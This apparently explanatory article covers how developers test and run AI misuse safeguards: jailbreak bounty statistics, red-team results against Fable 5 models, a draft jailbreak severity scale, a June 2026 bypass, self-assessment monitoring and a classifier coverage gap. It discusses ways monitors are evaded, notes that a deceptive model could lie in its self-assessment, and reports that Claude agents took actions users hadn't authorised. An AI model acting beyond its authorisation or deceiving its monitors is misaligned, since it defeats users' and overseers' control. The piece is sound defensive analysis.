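A true rate anywhere between 10 and 20 per million would fit all four intervals, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, so the production system and the last generation can also be compared directly. If the two were equally hard to break, the production system would still have had at most one of their 14 combined findings about 15% of the time. One more finding would have raised the production system's rate to 10.1 per million, above both the exchange classifier and the cascade.

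The evidence that the last-generation system was weaker than the three newer ones is somewhat better. The newer systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million, which is less than half the last-generation system's rate. If all four were equally strong, the last-generation system would do this badly by chance 4% to 5% of the time. The order of the newer three is unknown. If two of them had true rates of 8.8 and 5.1 per million, Anthropic would need about 8 million queries on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

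The real uncertainty is larger, because one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the cascade and the production system. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, showed testers sample questions with their rubrics and stopped charging their queries to a limited credit. Better guidance and higher rewards should produce more findings, but free queries may lead people to send more careless ones, which would lower the rate. The policy model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the last generation to Sonnet 4.5 in the production system. This affects the results because a finding counts only if the policy model fails too.

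The time testers needed is another measure of a system's strength. Testers found four jailbreaks that passed all eight questions on the last generation, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The production system's only serious finding took 30 hours and didn't pass all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system lasted as long before testers made their first finding. But the quickest of 13 findings will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally strong.

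No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme measures only what its participants can do for the money on offer. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the cascade's bounty programme missed jailbreaks that others found.

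### What a successful attack costs in quality

Jailbreaks that get past a monitor can also make the model's answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's science score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The test offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first jailbreak and only 15% under the second. With 198 questions, the second score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

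How much this helps the defender depends on the attacker. A novice who gets wrong answers half the time, and can't tell which half, will struggle to finish a long project, but an expert can discard the wrong answers. The protection may also shrink as models improve, because a damaged answer from a very capable model can still be better than an undamaged one from an older model. Multiple-choice questions measure these effects only roughly, since an attacker usually wants long instructions. Grading answers against those of an unprotected model is a more direct test, because an answer that has lost most of its useful content shouldn't pass.

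### Testing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had to test its cyber safeguards on tasks rather than questions, because the main danger was an agent carrying out an attack over many steps. It chose tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the safeguards were the likely reason. Many testers worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

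| Test | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, about five more looking for a universal one | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
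| 10a Labs, another testing company | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, on Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The private bounty had no successes in 2,000 submissions, but that is too few submissions to rule out a true rate of up to about 1,500 per million, which is 75 times the rate in the public bounty. Anthropic also lists several limits of the two programmes, including that participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker could do.

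The automated attacker's result is more informative because the attacker could go back. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards. The drop to 5% is too large to be an artifact of the test. Anthropic considers the remaining 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and also useful to defenders.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but didn't claim they were unbreakable. It planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

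The tests of Fable 5.1 in September 2026 gave similar results. Anthropic found it about as resistant to the automated attacker as Fable 5. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, used its own automated attacker to ask 200 questions. It got useful information on two of the 100 dual-use questions and none of the 100 harmful ones. Fable 5.2 has its own system card, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews. The earlier figures may not apply to Fable 5.2, because new classifiers and a new policy model can change the results in either direction.

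### What government testers found

After the first few hours with Fable 5's safeguards, AISI spent about two more days extending its jailbreak to longer tasks. It sometimes got the model to take several harmful steps in a row but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI was still working on this when Fable 5 launched. It cautioned that the results were interim and that the time it needed couldn't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

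The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic repaired a reported bypass in June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not publish the hours spent, number of attempts or success rates with this statement, so outsiders can't compare CAISI's assessment with AISI's findings. Both assessments can be right, since a system can be much harder to break than its competitors while experts can still get some answers from it within hours.

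Government testers can do more than bounty participants because developers give them more access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, early safeguards, and data about the classifiers. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

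That access depends on the developer. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that AISI had no part in testing the model before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The robustness results in the Fable 5.1 system card therefore come from Anthropic and companies it worked with. AISI can still test a model after launch, but by then attackers can already use any weakness it finds. In June, Anthropic had promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

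### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Counting jailbreaks treats a trick that reveals a harmless detail the same as one that unlocks every kind of cyberattack. Security teams rate the severity of ordinary software flaws with a shared standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In summer 2026 Anthropic published a draft of a similar standard for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

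The level depends on scores on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have, and speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many kinds of target and task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort or skill with language models to turn it into an attack |
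| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can't be lower than this, but it can be higher, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't repair the weakness soon.

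Adding the scores can give equal totals to jailbreaks that pose different risks. Suppose one jailbreak gives experts a lot of help but is narrow and secret, and scores 4, 1, 0 and 0. Another gives little help but is easy to find and use, and scores 1, 1, 1 and 2. Both total 5, although the first could do far more damage if it leaked. The assessor can use judgment to raise the first one's level, but Anthropic's draft doesn't specify who makes that judgment.

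The scores also change over time. Capability gain falls as other tools catch up, so a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would score zero today. A secret technique becomes more severe once someone publishes it. A rating therefore needs a date, and a developer has to repeat the assessment when circumstances change.

Anthropic has already used the four axes to describe its own results. It reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. In Anthropic's example, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, and it works on a model that offers attackers a lot of help. The statement doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak that experts took weeks to find and kept secret, because that might not count as critical.

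The people who report jailbreaks have the most obvious reason to dispute a rating. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. Four of the sessions ended with a working exploit, but Anthropic attributes the decisive steps to a second, weaker model and expects that such models could do as well unaided. Trajectory Labs could challenge this by running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker also claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

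Other researchers can check part of a rating. They can test a claim of low capability gain by giving the same task to other public models. They can't easily check how much more the model would do without its safeguards, because few people have access to a version without them.

Governments are better placed to contest a rating, since their testers may have that access and officials can act on their own view of the danger. In June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after a report of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. Rival developers have the expertise to contest a rating, but they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

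The developer does too, since it gains from a low rating and, under the draft, no independent body can overrule it. Publishing all four scores for each jailbreak, with the names of the models used for comparison, would at least let others see which judgment they disagree with.

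## Running the system after launch: repairs, offline checks and gaps in coverage

After launch, people keep looking for ways around a model's safeguards, and the developer has to make repairs while customers depend on the product. The developer also has to look for misuse that got through, decide what to do about the accounts behind it, and check that each safeguard is running on all the traffic it should cover.

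### The June 2026 bypass and repair

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. By Friday the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

That Friday, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the order cited national security without giving details. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the US and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

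Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after two and a half weeks offline.

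The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts used to calculate it. Anthropic warns that the classifier flags more harmless coding requests, but doesn't say how many more.

False positives from these repairs add up. If a system blocks whatever any of its classifiers flags, and each new classifier wrongly flags a different 0.01% of harmless requests, ten new classifiers will block 0.1% of harmless requests. A developer that adds a classifier in a hurry therefore has to make it more precise later or merge it into an existing one.

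### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among the models that found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique had only unblocked requests within the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution.

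Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The comparison with other models is good evidence that these answers gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced in weeks of use on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but officials deciding on 12 June had to judge this within days of the launch.

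Early reports were also less clear than Anthropic's later account. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards had kept the researchers from generating working exploit code. At the end of June, Anthropic acknowledged the demonstration code. Both statements can be true if the demonstration was not a working exploit, but an official who heard only the first might reasonably have wanted to check it.

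Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the bypass. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix it and return Fable 5 to general release. The government seems to have treated the bypass as a fault that Anthropic had to repair before it could keep selling the product, whereas Anthropic judged the bypass by how much it helped an attacker.

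A wide safety margin can count against a developer under the government's standard. The more harmless behaviour a system is meant to block, the more ways there are to get it to do something it was supposed to refuse, and each of these looks like a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic ended up blocking behaviour that it considered routine defensive work, which led to false flags for programmers.

The episode also led Anthropic to prepare for future jailbreak reports. Besides drafting its severity scale with other companies, it opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and to share the repairs for independent testing.

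### Checking conversations without blocking them

After the user has received the answer, an offline check examines the conversation and can flag it for review. It can reveal a jailbreak the developer doesn't know about, or a pattern visible only across many conversations, but it can't prevent the first harmful answer.

Offline checks also keep information from attackers. An attacker can see when a live monitor blocks an answer, and can keep changing the request until a version gets through. An offline check flags the conversation without any visible sign, so the attacker can't tell which version the monitor missed.

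Flagging conversations silently instead of blocking them makes repeated attempts work in the developer's favor. Suppose a monitor misses 22% of harmful conversations, each independently, and an attacker holds five. If the monitor blocks, the attacker needs only one miss, which has a 1 − 0.78<sup>5</sup>, or 71%, chance of happening. If it flags silently, the chance that the developer catches at least one conversation is 1 − 0.22<sup>5</sup>, or 99.95%. A real monitor's errors are correlated, so an attacker who happens to find a method it always misses may stay hidden. The developer also has to act on the flag, and the attacker already has the answers by then.

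### Anthropic's self-assessment

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used an offline check in which the model that held the conversation also judges it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how it works. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's reply records:

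- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- the reason for the assessment, in one sentence

The check takes little extra compute because the model's computations from processing the conversation are still in memory. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the added compute at under 2% on production traffic. Users don't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation that Claude reads on the next turn.

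凤凰网 also describes the training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Anthropic trained Claude to reproduce these assessments, but not the conversations they referred to, so that Claude wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful material. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward assessments for having a valid format and for correctly judging the harm, its category and subcategory, the refusal and the priority.

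On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they leave out harm that both models missed. Claude also learned the task from a stronger model and may miss the same kinds of harm that model does.

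A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a monitor that blocks answers. It is also high for a monitor that sends flags to reviewers, because most flags are false when misuse is rare. Reviewers on a large service could not read every flagged conversation, so they need the priority score to decide which to read first.

In a test of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. A developer with a weak policy model would therefore gain little from this method and do better with a separate monitor.

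The method seems to carry over to kinds of harm missing from its training. When Anthropic left out the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on the missing subject hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is useful after launch, when people find forms of misuse that the developer has no labelled examples of.

### Whether a model that was fooled can judge itself

When a model assesses its own output, a prompt that gets it to answer may also get it to judge the answer acceptable. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small moderation model understands less but is isolated from whatever led the main model to comply. A self-assessing model reads the jailbreak again just before it gives its verdict. It may also judge an answer more leniently because the answer is its own.

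The model should still provide some protection, because it has a different task and can now see the complete answer. An attacker has to write a prompt that works for both tasks, without seeing any of the assessments.

A live test suggests that the objection is partly right. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment used as a live block reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded without it still did. The article attributes this to attackers who saw each block and tried again, but the model may also have remained fooled when it judged itself. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

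The published 78% recall covers conversations with a potentially harmful request, including those where Claude refused. Those are probably the easy cases, because a model that has just refused a request has already recognised the harm. Recall could be much lower when Claude answered. As an invented example, suppose Claude refused in 700 of 1,000 such conversations and self-assessment flagged 95% of those, or 665. To reach 780 flags in total, it would need to flag only 115 of the other 300, a recall of 38%. Each assessment already records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could calculate and publish recall for only the harmful requests that Claude answered.

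Self-assessment has nevertheless found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other safeguards missed. O'Shei expects companies to use it together with controls that the model can't influence. This is sensible because external classifiers can catch some of the cases in which the model is fooled both when it responds and when it assesses itself.

Self-assessment is less trustworthy for harm that the model causes on its own initiative, because a model that deliberately deceived its users could also lie in its assessment. Even so, self-assessments have recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, did things that the user hadn't authorised.

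### From flags to accounts

Every night, Anthropic's system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. Choosing accounts by their number of ordinary flags would mostly select large customers. At a 1% false-positive rate, a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags.

凤凰网 reports that in one investigation, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It also reports that in September 2026, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate scams in which criminals win victims' trust before taking their money. An administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction naming a system that legitimate security testers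 have permission to study. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on other systems.

Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* sets out rules for customers who use Claude Fable through Google. Authorised Google employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain. Google may suspend a customer who doesn't address the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated.

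Mistaken bans still happen. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* shows about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, and roughly 1,700 (3%) succeeded. The share of all bans that were wrong may differ from 3%, because some people with a good case never appeal, some guilty users do, and Anthropic itself decides the appeals.

Investigations also show which models attackers use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models; the exception was a distillation case on a Fable or Mythos-class model. Fable 5's safeguards may have deterred attackers, but the model was available for less than three months of that period, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic found. If recall falls on smaller Claude models as it did in the test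 of four sizes, self-assessment is weakest on some of the models that attackers were using.

### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its regular risk report that its biological-weapons classifiers had never run on a large body of traffic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the traffic came from contractors who talk to models and rate their answers for use in training. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 contractors produced around 133 million exchanges, and most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

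The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached the people who review flags. When a log has no flags for a group of users, the developer can't tell from the log alone whether those users did nothing wrong or nobody was checking.

Outside vendors had hired the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job with one of them, for example as a red teamer.

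Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that people checked the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help.

The result is reassuring, but Sonnet 5 can miss things too. If it judged only what the contractors wrote, it could have overlooked an innocent-looking question that drew out a dangerous answer. A malicious contractor would also be hardest to spot in the 378 red-teaming transcripts, since a red teamer's job is to ask for dangerous material.

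Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, did not cover the contractor traffic, so it couldn't reveal the gap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of other gaps like it. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think there was a good chance they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak. In another example from the risk report, a few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview that let them hold unrestricted conversations. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

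### Measuring the share of traffic each layer sees

A developer can look for such gaps by comparing the number of exchanges the policy model produces with the number of verdicts from each monitor. This works only if each monitor records a verdict for every exchange, including those it labels harmless. The developer also has to count the exchanges on the policy model's servers, because a count taken at the monitor leaves out any that never reached it.

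The contractors' 133 million exchanges come to about 12 million a month. The following table places them in an invented service with a billion exchanges a month:

| Route | Exchanges per month | Monitor verdicts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 600 million | 600 million | 100% |
| API | 388 million | 388 million | 100% |
| Contractors | 12 million | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 million | 988 million | 98.8% |

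The breakdown by route shows that one group has no protection. Overall coverage of 98.8% doesn't reveal this, because such a small shortfall could come from lost records. The total is also a poor guide to risk, because attackers aren't spread evenly over the traffic. A monitor with 95% recall would catch about 94% of harmful answers if they were evenly spread, but none if they all came through the unprotected route.

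To check that a verdict leads to a block, which counting can't show, the developer can regularly send a harmful test request through each route and confirm that the system both blocks and logs it. Separate switches for blocking and logging would also have helped, since an internal team that needs unblocked answers rarely needs logging turned off too.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal uses of the company's most advanced agents. Anthropic is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

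### Customers who don't want their data kept

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, want zero data retention, which means that automated systems analyse prompts and answers and then discard them. Live monitors can still work, but nobody can later search the conversations for a newly discovered jailbreak or connect a series of requests that look harmless individually.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company requires 30 days of data retention from Fable 5 onwards because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. It adds that some of this misuse comes from people using a company's stolen credentials, which is hard to detect without a record of how the account is normally used.

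Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, keeps a record of conversations but lets customers store it in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any flags straight to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

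Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. They also have to find staff to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank already has people cleared to read sensitive records, and they can probably tell an employee's normal work from an intruder's better than Anthropic could.

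The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials or a dishonest employee. If the customer is the attacker, it receives the warnings about its own misuse, so Anthropic still needs live blocking and some control over who is eligible. Misuse spread across several companies may also be harder to connect when each company reviews only its own flags.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so it couldn't search their past conversations for misuse. This gap was deliberate, unlike the contractor gap, but it belongs in the same coverage table.
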